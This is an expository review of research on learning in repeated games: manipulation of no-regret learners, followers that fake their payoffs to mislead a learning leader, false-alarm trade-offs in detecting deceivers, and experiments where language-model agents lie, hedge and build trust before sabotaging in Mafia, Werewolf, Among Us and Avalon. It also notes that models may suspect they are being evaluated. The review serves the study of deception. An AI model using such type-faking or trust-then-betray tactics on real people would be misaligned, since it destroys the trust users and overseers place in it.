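*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that in almost any game where every equilibrium involves randomising, a player whose opponent uses a no-swap-regret learning rule can earn significantly more by dropping its own.

The protection can also take a long time to arrive. For payoffs between 0 and $h$, Hartline gives an upper bound on average swap regret of

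$$2h\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{n}}$$

with $k$ actions and $n$ rounds. With three actions and twelve rounds, this comes to about 1.05$h$, which is more than a learner could lose even if it played as badly as possible. Reducing the bound to 0.05$h$ takes about 5,300 rounds. The guarantee is therefore of no use in games as short as the ones that Alon and colleagues simulated. The column player in the hidden-matrix game couldn't use these rules anyway, since a learner has to see at least its own payoff after each round.

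The optimizer can gain a lot even when the learner's swap regret is small. Hartline describes a game in which the optimizer wins 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, by playing Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response to Up is Right. But if the learner always played Left, the optimizer could win 1 a round, while the learner's swap regret would be only 0.01 a round. If the learner's rule allows for payoffs of up to 1, it takes about 5.5 million rounds before the bound above guarantees that the optimizer averages less than 0.1.

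### When both players gain from a manipulable rule

Avoiding swap regret can also prevent cooperation. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, give an example in which the learner chooses A, B or C and the optimizer chooses R or S. Here the learner's payoff comes first, and the extra 0.1 in row B again stands for any small positive number:

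| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| **C** | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

Both players do well with C and R. But B always earns the learner slightly more than C would, so a learner without swap regret almost never plays C. The optimizer then does best by committing to S. The learner answers with A, and they earn 3 and 1.

Suppose the learner instead commits to alternating between C and A as long as the optimizer alternates between R and S, and to using a no-swap-regret rule if the optimizer ever deviates. The learner now averages 5 and the optimizer 2. The learner has no ordinary regret, since playing B throughout would have averaged only 4.6. It has swap regret, because it would have earned more by playing B whenever it played C. Both players can do better by choosing C and R more often. The learner has no ordinary regret as long as they do this in at most 90%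 of rounds. At 90%, the learner averages 6.6 and the optimizer 2.8.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, study how to compare rules when the learner doesn't know what the optimizer wants. They call a rule Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well against every possible optimizer and significantly better against some. To compare rules, they use each rule's "menu", the set of long-run average outcomes that an optimizer can bring about against it. The optimizer picks its favourite outcome from this menu.

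All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, so an optimizer has no long-run reason to prefer one over another. This menu is Pareto-optimal and is contained in the menu of every no-regret rule. Exponential weights is not Pareto-optimal in some games, because another rule would do better for the learner against some optimizers and no worse against the rest. However, infinitely many rules are Pareto-optimal, and some of them add outcomes that benefit both players, as in the example with A, B and C. Avoiding swap regret is therefore a sound default for a learner that knows nothing about its opponent, but a learner that knows something may do better.

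### Planning for a known range of opponents

A learner may have a list of possible optimizer types and know how likely each one is. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* shows how to find the no-regret rule with the highest expected payoff in this situation. The method assigns each type a long-run outcome and chooses the assignment that is best for the learner on average, subject to three conditions:

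- The learner has no regret in any of the outcomes.
- No type prefers an outcome meant for another type.
- Each type gets at least its Stackelberg value.

The second condition removes the incentive to imitate another type, since doing so gets the optimizer an outcome it likes no better than its own. The third ensures that each type accepts its outcome, even though it could refuse to cooperate and get its Stackelberg value from the no-swap-regret rule that the learner would then fall back on. Linear programming solves the problem efficiently.

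The resulting rule also gives some protection against an optimizer whose type isn't on the list. That optimizer can choose one of the listed outcomes, an outcome available against a no-swap-regret learner, or a mixture of these. It may therefore get more than its Stackelberg value, but only through an outcome the rule already allows another type, and the learner still has no regret.

A learner that doesn't require no regret may do better, but finding the best rule becomes much harder. The known method is efficient only when the game or the list of types is small. There is an efficient rule for a learner that wants to maximise its payoff against the worst type on the list. The learner starts with an optimistic target and lowers it whenever the optimizer's play shows that it is unattainable.

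### Attackers that fake their type

Researchers have studied this kind of masquerade in security games, where a defender commits to a random pattern of patrols and an attacker observes the pattern before striking. The defender, who is the learner here, tries different patrols, infers the attacker's payoffs from the responses, and then settles on the patrols that work best against an attacker with those payoffs.

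*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at target A and 1 at target B, and a failed one is worth nothing. A defender that knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time and B the rest, which makes both targets worth 0.75 to the attacker on average. By convention, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so it attacks A and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

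Now suppose the attacker responds to every patrol as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker strikes A and averages 1.5, while the defender loses 0.5. As long as the attacker keeps this up, no test, including one like the ℵ-mechanism, can tell it apart from an attacker that really values the targets equally.

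In this example, the attacker leads the defender to think the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in such security games can always do best by misleading the defender into playing its minimax strategy, which the defender could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis beyond security games and shows that a follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal fake payoffs.

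The defender can respond by making the disguise leave the attacker worse off. If the attacker appears to value the targets equally, the defender can guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker that really did value them equally would now strike B, so an impostor must also strike B to keep up the disguise. The impostor then gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

The defender needs to commit in advance to a response for each apparent type. If it guarded B a little less in every case, an attacker that had revealed its real payoffs would switch to B, and the defender would lose 0.76 instead of 0.25. If it had special responses for only some types, the attacker could imitate one of the others by pretending that A is worth slightly more than 1.

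*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies such policies for a defender that knows how likely each type is. In its example, a ranger protects two conservation areas from a poacher, who is equally likely to be one of two types. If the ranger assumes the poacher is the type it appears to be, the ranger's average payoff is 0, because one type gains by imitating the other. The best single patrol for both types also averages 0. The ranger averages about 0.25 with a separate response for each apparent type, chosen so that neither type gains by imitating the other. But finding even an approximately optimal policy of this kind is computationally hard in general.

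Both papers assume that the attacker keeps acting consistently with its pretended type. Gan, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker could earn more by reverting to its real preferences, but leave this out because it would alert the defender. The threat of discovery weakens near the end of a game, as it does with the ℵ-mechanism.

A follower's deception can help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player commits first, a truthful follower always defects, so the leader defects too and both get −2. If the follower acts as though it prefers mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating and both get −1.

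### Private information and sequences of moves

The results on swap regret so far apply to games in which each player simply picks an action each round. In a Bayesian game, such as an auction, players can also base their actions on private information. In a sequential game, such as poker or bargaining, they make several moves in turn. Swap regret has no single natural definition in either kind of game.

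For example, suppose a bidder sometimes values the item highly and sometimes doesn't, and bids aggressively half the time in either case. This could be an even mixture of "always bid aggressively" and "never bid aggressively", or of "bid aggressively only when the value is high" and "bid aggressively only when the value is low". A swap that replaces "always bid aggressively" with something else would change the first mixture but not the second, even though both produce the same behaviour.

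In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) solve this with a measure called profile swap regret. They split the average record of play into pairs, each consisting of a strategy for the learner and one for the optimizer. For each pair, they calculate how much the learner would have gained by best-responding to the optimizer's strategy. Many splits are possible, and they use the one with the smallest total gain. They prove that an optimizer can't manipulate a learner if and only if the learner's profile swap regret per round goes to zero.

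They also give the first efficient learning rules with this guarantee. Against these rules, an optimizer can gain at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{dT}$ more than its Stackelberg value over $T$ rounds, where $d$ measures the size of the game. Calculating the profile swap regret of a given record of play is computationally hard, so a learner can be sure that its regret is low without being able to work out what it is. The learner also has to see the optimizer's strategies. If it sees only what each of its own actions would have earned, it needs to satisfy a stricter condition.

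### Several learners at once

The protection can fail when an optimizer faces more than one learner, as the owner of an online marketplace does when many sellers use pricing algorithms. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an optimizer can manipulate a group of learners even if none of them has swap regret.

In their example, an optimizer and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners disagree with each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method and randomise independently. They see the same history, so they always have the same probability $p$ of choosing 1, and they disagree with probability

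$$2p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The optimizer therefore wants to keep $p$ close to one half, which it can do by alternating between 0 and 1. This keeps the two numbers balanced at all times and earns it almost exactly 0.5 a round. A fixed strategy does worse. If the optimizer favours one number, both learners learn to choose it and agree more often. Even if it tosses a fair coin each round, one number will by chance come up more often for a while, and both learners will lean the same way.

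Each learner matches the optimizer about half the time and would do no better by replacing its 0s or its 1s, so neither has swap regret. A person would soon notice the alternation and predict the next move, but swap regret does not account for the order of the optimizer's moves.

The advantage in this example is small. The proof guarantees that, in a long game, alternating earns the optimizer at least about 0.00001 more per round than any fixed strategy. For a fair coin, a rough calculation from the same formulas gives about 0.014. The example shows that the guarantee for one learner doesn't carry over to several, but it doesn't show how much an optimizer could gain in a real market.

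Collina and colleagues also construct rules that protect a group of learners who don't share private random numbers. In each round, all the learners compute the same Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, which they build from the history of play, and each plays its own part. The optimizer then gains nothing in the long run by changing its strategy over time. But computing a Nash equilibrium can take impractically long in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient rules can give this protection in every game unless finding equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

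The joint protection also depends on every learner following the agreed rule. To guard against defectors, each learner can compare its payoffs with what it would expect if the others complied. If the difference grows too large to be chance, it switches permanently to Blum and Mansour's method, much as a player with the ℵ-mechanism abandons its beliefs when its rewards no longer fit them. The learner still has no swap regret after switching, but the group loses its protection against the optimizer.

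## Choosing a policy when the opponent may be simple, honest or deceptive

The learning rules in the previous section protect a player without identifying its opponent, but they can need thousands of rounds. In a short game, a player has to decide sooner whether to trust. If it defends itself at the first sign of deception, it will often punish harmless partners, which is a false alarm. If it waits for strong evidence, it may miss a deceiver who poses as a harmless partner and profits in the meantime. A player usually can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

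### When suspicion is worth its cost

Animals face a similar problem with predators. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why panic, coughing and other bodily defences are so often unnecessary. An animal that hears a noise can flee, which uses 100 calories, or stay and risk losing 10,000 if the noise came from a lion. If fleeing prevents the whole loss, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms, although that is strictly true only when the probability of a lion is 1%.

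In Nesse's example, fleeing costs the same whether or not there is a lion. A defence against another player often costs more against some opponents than others. Suppose that acting on suspicion gains the player $B$ if the opponent is a deceiver and loses it $C$ if the opponent is harmless. If $p$ is the probability of a deceiver, the player should act when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

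In the hidden-matrix game, an opponent who keeps playing Bottom may be honest, with matrix G₂, or a deceiver, with matrix G₁. Against an honest opponent, the column player loses nothing by playing Left and 2 a round by playing Right. Against a deceiver, the column player loses 4 a round by playing Left and wins 2 by playing Right. Right is therefore 6 better than Left against a deceiver and 2 worse against an honest opponent, so the column player should choose Right if deception is more than 25% likely.

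An alarm may not raise the probability of deception enough to change the column player's best choice. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* compares the expected costs of each response to an alarm on a computer network, and finds that the best decision can be to ignore an alarm or to act without one. Suppose 5% of row players are deceivers, and a test flags 90% of deceivers and 30% of honest players. Out of 1,000 row players, it flags 45 deceivers and 285 honest players. Only 14% of the flagged players are deceivers, so the column player should still choose Left.

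### Why the player can't simply calculate the odds

To use this rule, a player needs to know how likely a deceiver is to behave the way its opponent has, and a DoM(0) player can't work that out.

The missing number can change the decision. Suppose there are no uninformed row players and 30% of row players are deceivers. Each deceiver opens with the misleading row with probability $q$ and then sticks to its choice, while honest players always choose the row that suits the matrix. After seeing Bottom, the column player should give G₁ a probability of $0.3q$. This is 30% if deceivers always mislead, which makes Right better, but 15% if they mislead half the time, which makes Left better.

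The value of $q$ also depends on how the column player responds. If the column player always chose Right to be safe, a row player that knew this would have no reason to mislead it, because the row player could win 2 every round by playing the row that suits the matrix. If the column player then started trusting its opponent again, the row player would again gain by misleading it. Nesse's calculation avoids this problem by treating the lion's behaviour as fixed.

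In the ultimatum game, the rule also leaves out deterrence. Refusing an offer costs the receiver money even if the sender is a deceiver, so $B$ is negative and a receiver following the rule would never refuse. A player therefore has to judge a policy of punishment by comparing the outcomes of whole games with and without it.

### False alarms in the ultimatum game

False alarms can build up quickly in the ℵ-mechanism's tests. At ω = 0.3, its reward check accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles, so a single check rejects about 60% of truly random senders.

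Since a random sender has to pass in every round, these errors add up. If the twelve checks were independent, only one random sender in about 60,000 would pass them all. They are not independent, because a total near the middle of the band in one round will probably still be inside it in the next. Taking this into account for offers in steps of 0.1 gives these approximate figures:

| Rounds checked | Random senders that have passed every reward check |
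|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 12 | 1% |

The first figure is above 40% because the band includes the offers at its edges. The compression test would reject some of the remaining senders.

Alon and colleagues had the same problem when they simulated their 25 combinations of δ and ω with random senders. The mechanism falsely rejected a random sender in fewer than half the games with both parameters at 0.1, and in nearly all of them with strict settings. They describe the mechanism as overly aggressive. The number of runs behind these results is unclear, since the paper's text gives 50 for each combination but the caption to a chart of the receiver's rewards gives 20. For a false-alarm rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 11 with 20.

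No combination was best against every sender. Loose tests worked well against both the random sender and the DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.5. Against the DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1, the receiver did best with a stricter reward check, but that check also rejects more random senders.

Even the loosest combination reduced the receiver's earnings with a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round, while the tests raised earnings against a deceiver by at most about 0.1. If a single setting could achieve both results, more than half of all senders would have to be deceivers for the tests to raise the receiver's average earnings. Alon and colleagues didn't include honest threshold senders in this comparison, so the receiver's losses from false alarms against them are unknown.

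Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm could be another cause of paranoia besides over-mentalising. Unlike someone who over-mentalises, someone with an oversensitive alarm may only feel that something is wrong, without any theory of what their opponent is plotting. Ordinary errors in their expectations could produce the same feeling, even if nobody is behaving strategically.

### Adapting to different opponents while enforcing a fair share

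Instead of punishing anyone it can't identify, a player could punish only opponents that leave it less than a fair share. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, designed an algorithm that does this, called Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF). They introduce the problem with a version of Chicken in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column yields | Column insists |
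|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Row insists** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If the row player only learns the best response, the column player can insist every time. The row player then yields and gets 0.25, while the column player gets 1. DiGiovanni and Tewari call this bullying. The players could instead take turns insisting, for instance by tossing a coin that both can see, and average 0.625 each. In LAFF, this is the fair outcome. In general, the fair outcome is the one that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over what each can guarantee itself (0.25 in this game).

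LAFF tries a series of policies, starting with those that could earn the most:

| Step | Policy | Opponent it suits | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn the best response | follows a fixed rule that is very generous | 1 |
| 2 | Insist | adapts to anything | 1 |
| 3 | Learn the best response | follows a fixed rule that allows a fair share | 0.625 |
| 4 | Take turns and punish violations | adapts, but only to a fair division | 0.625 |
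| 5 | Learn the best response | follows any other fixed rule that isn't exploitative | 0.25 |
| 6 | Guarantee the safe minimum | anyone else | – |

The agent moves to the next step if its average reward falls short of the target by more than chance would explain. This allowance for chance shrinks the longer the agent uses a policy.

While LAFF is learning a best response, it also checks whether it is getting a fair share. Against a player that always insists, the best response is to yield, but that would give LAFF only 0.25, so LAFF starts taking turns instead. The opponent then averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 it could have had by taking turns too. LAFF averages 0.125, half of what it would get by yielding.

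In some games, taking turns isn't enough to discourage violations. LAFF then adds a punishment of $K'$ rounds, the shortest that will work:

$$K' = \left\lceil \frac{r+\epsilon}{\mu_E-\mu_S} \right\rceil$$

Here $r$ is the most the opponent can gain from a violation, $\mu_E$ is its fair payoff per round, $\mu_S$ is what it can get while LAFF punishes it, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. If a violation gains the opponent 0.4 and each round of punishment lowers its payoff by 0.15, three rounds are enough to outweigh the gain. Unlike a player using grim trigger, LAFF then gives the opponent another chance.

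DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's average shortfall is very likely to shrink towards zero against every kind of opponent it is designed for. Making the game a thousand times as long reduces their bound on the shortfall to roughly a tenth of its value. They also prove that an opponent with a fixed, exploitative rule can't average more than its fair share in the long run. However, the proof has to exclude unpredictable opponents that would earn more than their fair share while LAFF played safe. LAFF can't distinguish these from exploiters, so it punishes them too. The trade-off between false alarms and misses therefore remains, and LAFF's definition of fairness settles it in advance.

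DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games of 200,000 rounds each. A program called Bully averaged 0.85 against an ordinary learning program, which averaged 0.68. Against LAFF, Bully averaged 0.61 and LAFF averaged 0.55. LAFF scored 0.13 less than the ordinary learner but lowered Bully's score by 0.24. Of the eight programs in the tournament, LAFF itself scored highest against LAFF, so a user who expected to meet LAFF would have had no reason to choose a more aggressive program.

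In three games, LAFF kept underperforming against harmless opponents. DiGiovanni and Tewari think the settings of its tests may be the cause, because they had to tune those settings on other games.

LAFF wouldn't solve the receiver's problem in the ultimatum game, because it needs both players' payoffs to calculate a fair share and the receiver doesn't know the sender's threshold. Its guarantee against exploitation also covers only opponents whose rule stays the same, whereas a DoM(1) deceiver can behave well for a while and then stop. DiGiovanni and Tewari also acknowledge that a fixed standard of fairness may prevent cooperation with a partner that follows a different but equally reasonable one.

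### Why no policy can suit every partner

LAFF covers only a few kinds of opponent because the best policy against one may rule out the best policy against another. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best response to an opponent that always cooperates is to defect every time, while the best response to one that uses grim trigger is to cooperate every time. A player can tell the two apart only by defecting, after which the grim-trigger opponent never cooperates again.

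Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that learning can fail even if the partner forgives every mistake. In their main example, two players each choose one of $N$ actions and score 1 if they match. The partner is forgiving in that past mistakes never change the average score the learner can get by committing to one action for good.

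Loftin and Oliehoek construct a different partner for each kind of learner. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, it reliably matches only the action the learner was least likely to settle on. If the learner never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long it will stay with each action and starts matching that action just after the learner has probably given up on it. The learner then succeeds only by chance, about once every $N$ rounds.

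Some learners may either settle or keep experimenting. For any learner, Loftin and Oliehoek prove that some forgiving partner will leave it short of the best fixed action by an average of almost

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

This is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The partners in the proof are unrealistic. Each one knows the learner's algorithm and uses that knowledge to delay cooperation, which would make no sense for someone who wanted to cooperate. For some learners, no computer program could carry out the partner's strategy. But a more ordinary partner can cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose the partner chooses the best response to everything the learner has done so far. If the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds and then tries another for 500, the partner won't have switched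 yet. The new action will look worthless, although it would work if the learner kept playing it.

Loftin and Oliehoek propose assuming that a partner adapts rationally. For example, it might use a complicated strategy only if it expected to earn more than with a simple one, or it might have a limited depth of reasoning. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, instead make assumptions about the opponents' memory. They measure how much more a player could have earned by choosing differently, taking into account how its opponents would have reacted, whereas swap regret treats the opponents' moves as fixed. They prove that a player can't always keep this kind of regret low if its opponents have perfect memory.

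Liu and colleagues therefore assume that events matter less the older they are. In one example of this condition, if the last nine rounds are the same, earlier events can change the probability of an action by only about 0.1%. Under conditions like this, the average regret of their algorithms shrinks towards zero, provided that the strategies used for comparison don't change too quickly. Some of the algorithms also require the opponents to change slowly.

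These results show another drawback of permanent punishment. An honest sender may not know which offers will set off a receiver's alarm. If the receiver refuses every offer after the first alarm, the sender cannot use what it learned from its mistake, as it could with a receiver that forgives.

### Harming a well-meaning partner

The threat of punishment works on any opponent that foresees it and would lose from it, including one that never meant to deceive. A weaker player can use such a threat to exploit a stronger, well-meaning partner. In Chicken, a player that always insists threatens to leave both with nothing. A partner that foresees this and cares about its own payoff will yield, so the insisting player gets four times as much.

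The same thing can happen in the ultimatum game. Suppose a receiver commits to refusing any offer below 0.8. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 might have been willing to offer half from the start, but if it foresees the refusals, it will offer 0.8, because a gain of 0.1 is better than nothing.

LAFF exploits accommodating partners at its second step. In the tournament, it averaged 0.90 against the ordinary learning program, which averaged 0.66. Two copies of that program averaged 0.83 and 0.74 against each other. DiGiovanni and Tewari count this exploitation as an advantage, since they set out to protect LAFF from being exploited, not its partners. A designer who wanted to protect both would have to leave out the second step.

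A generous partner can also trigger the alarm, because the reward check in the ℵ-mechanism has an upper limit. Suppose a sender offers 0.7 in every round. In round 2 if ω = 0.3, or round 5 if ω = 0.1, the receiver's total exceeds the limit for a random sender. A threshold sender would rarely offer so much, so the receiver would soon find that no sender type fits the offers. It would forgo a total reward of 7 by refusing every offer from round 3 onwards, or 4.9 by refusing from round 6 onwards.

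Even a sender that offered exactly half each time would probably set off the alarm. Its offers would be too repetitive for a random sender and too high for a threshold sender.

Alon and colleagues recognise that their agents may need to respond differently to partners who give more than expected. How much a player should worry that the generosity is bait depends on the game. A receiver in the ultimatum game sees each offer before answering, so it can accept a generous one without risking anything later. The investor in the trust game must send money first, so a trustee can behave well for several rounds to persuade the investor to risk more, then keep it all.

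### Graded responses

False alarms do less harm if the response to them is mild. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* studies attackers who feed false readings to an automated production system. Lowering the alarm threshold raised false alarms from about 1.5% to 5% of runs and detection of one kind of attack from 29% to 53%. The system responds to an alarm only by ignoring one sensor, which increased costs by 1 to 4% when there was no attack, while one type of undetected attack increased them by 62 to 75%. Under Nesse's rule, if ignoring the sensor prevents all the damage, the system should do so when such an attack is more than about 1 to 6% likely. In a second experiment, where each sensor mattered more, the attack would have to be more than about 15 to 39% likely.

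An all-or-nothing response can be better when speed matters. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* describes an impala that hears a sound too loud for a mouse but not clearly loud enough for a lion. It could investigate first, but panicking at once may save its life. Players who take turns have less need to hurry, but a deceived column player in the hidden-matrix game still loses 4 in every round it spends gathering more evidence.

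Alon and colleagues suggest a graded measure of fit, which a player could use to mix its normal policy with its fallback policy, relying more on the fallback as the fit got worse. An accidental slip would then do little harm, and the partner could win back trust. But a deceiver could keep the player's suspicion just low enough to gain more from deception than it lost to punishment. Alon and colleagues also suggest adjusting the parameters during play, which would let a player become more lenient towards honest partners, but a deceiver could behave well at first to loosen the tests.

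To avoid these problems, a player can tie the severity of its response to what the opponent would gain. As an illustration, suppose the receiver in the ultimatum game always accepts 0.3 or more and accepts lower offers only some of the time:

| Offer | Probability of accepting | Average gain, sender with threshold 0.5 | Average gain, sender with threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
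| 0.1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A sender with a threshold of 0.1 does best by offering 0.3. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains the same from any offer up to 0.3, and would prefer 0.3 if the receiver refused lower offers slightly more often. The receiver doesn't need to identify the sender, and a misleading opening offer has no effect because the receiver ignores earlier rounds. The receiver would get about 0.3 a round from either DoM(1) sender. Against a random sender, it would get only about 0.01 a round less than if it accepted every offer. Both results are better than those Alon and colleagues report for the ℵ-mechanism, but their senders choose with some randomness, while these calculations assume that the sender always picks its best offer.

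This policy still relies on commitment and works only if the sender knows the probabilities or has time to learn them. The receiver also needs some idea of the possible thresholds, because a sender with a threshold of 0.8 would lose from any accepted offer above 0.2. The policy would do badly against a simple threshold sender, because accepting even one low offer would give up the even split that a DoM(0) receiver could have bargained for.

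## How well language-model agents detect and resist deceivers

Unlike the simulated players in the formal models, language models can talk, so they can lie, invent excuses and accuse each other. Researchers also have to infer a language model's beliefs from what it writes and does. Most experiments use party games in which some players have secret roles. A few use poker, bargaining or tasks that involve protecting confidential information.

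Players in these party games know that the group may contain a deceiver, a warning that a receiver in the ultimatum game doesn't get. Researchers also rarely measure a model's depth of mentalising, and a larger or more capable model may not reason more deeply about other players.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game that does vary what players believe about each other. Agents promise to contribute tokens and then decide how many to give. Some agents believe the others are all AI systems, some believe they are all human, and some don't know. But none of these beliefs establishes whether the others are honest. The game also counts any large gap between promise and contribution as deception, whatever the reason.

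In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent secretly has information that the others lack. The paper warns that a model that treats the setting as a game may give less weight to the consequences of deception than it would in real use. The model may also guess that researchers are evaluating it.

### Choosing between two accusers

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the party game Mafia to a single decision. A mafioso kills one of two villagers at night, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the remaining villager decides the game and would be right half the time by guessing.

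Ten models played 14,000 games in 140 combinations. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, the larger and generally stronger model, did so 50.6% of the time. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 told the detective that it was leaning towards believing her and then voted to arrest her.

Costa and Vicente found that a short formula predicts the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$:

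$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

In the formula, $m$ measures how well the mafioso deceives, $d$ how well the detective gets the truth across, and $v$ how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Costa and Vicente tested the formula on combinations they had held back, and its squared error was 77% lower than if they had always predicted 50%.

The parameter $v$ is labeled the villager's ability to detect deception, but it measures how closely the villager follows the more convincing speaker. Raising $v$ from 1 to 2 lowers the mafioso's chance from 27% to 12% if $m - d$ is −1, but raises it from 73% to 88% if $m - d$ is +1. A villager who scores well against mediocre liars could therefore do very badly against an excellent one. The models also responded to details unrelated to the truth. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, and players called Bob did 2.2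 points better than players called Diana.

### When looking guilty is a strategy

In ordinary Mafia, a villager can do well by voting for whoever seems most suspicious, without considering what each player wants. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a third side to Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, so that this shortcut fails. The new player, the Jester, wins only if the others vote it out, in which case everyone else loses. A suspicious player could now be a werewolf, whom the villagers should vote out, or the Jester, whom they should leave alone.

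GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played 20 ten-player games, with the same model playing every role in a game. The Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the two werewolves 8%. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of their games, which lost them the game immediately.

GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games without the Jester and 35% of games with it. Mittal concludes that the villagers had won those 11 games by reading surface cues, not by reasoning about other players' goals. This is plausible, but the Jester also gives villagers a new way to lose, so even good reasoners would have won less often. A comparison with human players would show how much of the drop comes from the change in rules.

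In half the main games, the model playing the Jester could read notes on what had worked for it before. Mittal also ran a larger test with GPT-4.1, in which these notes raised the Jester's win rate from 63% (32 games) to 93% (30 games). The other players had no notes, so only the Jester learned from earlier games.

### Vague answers in Among Us

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), copies of Llama 3.2 played 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with four to eight players. Crewmates complete tasks and vote in meetings to eject impostors, who try to kill crewmates unnoticed. The impostors won more often overall, and their advantage grew with their number.

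Impostors seldom lied outright. They mostly gave vague or hedged answers, and did so more under pressure, but this was not reliably linked to winning. Much of this behaviour, like the impostor's in *Hidden Agenda*, is closer to concealment than to deception.

The number and length of discussions had little effect on whether the crewmates won, but crews that voted out more players won more often. Because the same model played both sides, the experiment can't show whether these evasions would have fooled a better detector, or whether a better liar would have gained more from lying.

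### Reputation in repeated Avalon

In Avalon, the evil players are a minority who know each other and hide among the good players. Players take turns proposing teams for missions, and any evil player on a team can secretly make the mission fail. The good side needs three successful missions.

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) reports on 188 games played by copies of GPT-5.1. In the main series, the same five agents played 50 games, with roles reassigned at random each time. After every game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other, which they could read in later games. In the last 30 games, the two agents with the best reputations joined 46% more teams than the two with the worst.

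This trust had little basis. When roles are random, an agent's previous role is no evidence of its present one, so an evil player with a good reputation would get more chances to sabotage missions. Reputations could still help if agents learned how each player behaves in each role. In the notes, one agent, Bob, was called "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. But the writers already knew his role, so they may have found him straightforward only in hindsight. Some agents saw the danger of relying on past games. In game 35, Bob warned the others that it could be a trap.

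Ellawela also varied how long the model could reason before acting. Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed to build trust, giving up an immediate gain for a later one, as the deceivers in the formal models do. They did this in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, in none of the 6 matching games with low effort, and in 27 of 76 other low-effort games. More reasoning probably encourages this strategy, but the samples are too small to say by how much.

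### Opponent models in poker

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) tried to measure how deeply agents reason about each other. Three Claude agents played 100 hands of Texas hold'em in each of 20 sessions. The agents could keep notes between hands in half the sessions. They had a guide to poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

Other language models then graded the agents' reasoning. An agent reached level 2 by labelling an opponent, for example as aggressive, and level 3 by predicting what an opponent would do in a given situation. Level 5 required recursive reasoning, such as noting that an opponent had adapted to the agent's raises. Agents with notes typically reached levels 3 to 5, while agents without notes stayed at level 0 in every session.

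The complete separation between the groups is less impressive than it looks because the graders worked from written notes, which Lin and Hou had forbidden the other agents to write. Those agents could have reasoned about their opponents without leaving anything to grade. The levels also describe what agents wrote, whereas in the formal models, depth of mentalising determines how an agent plans.

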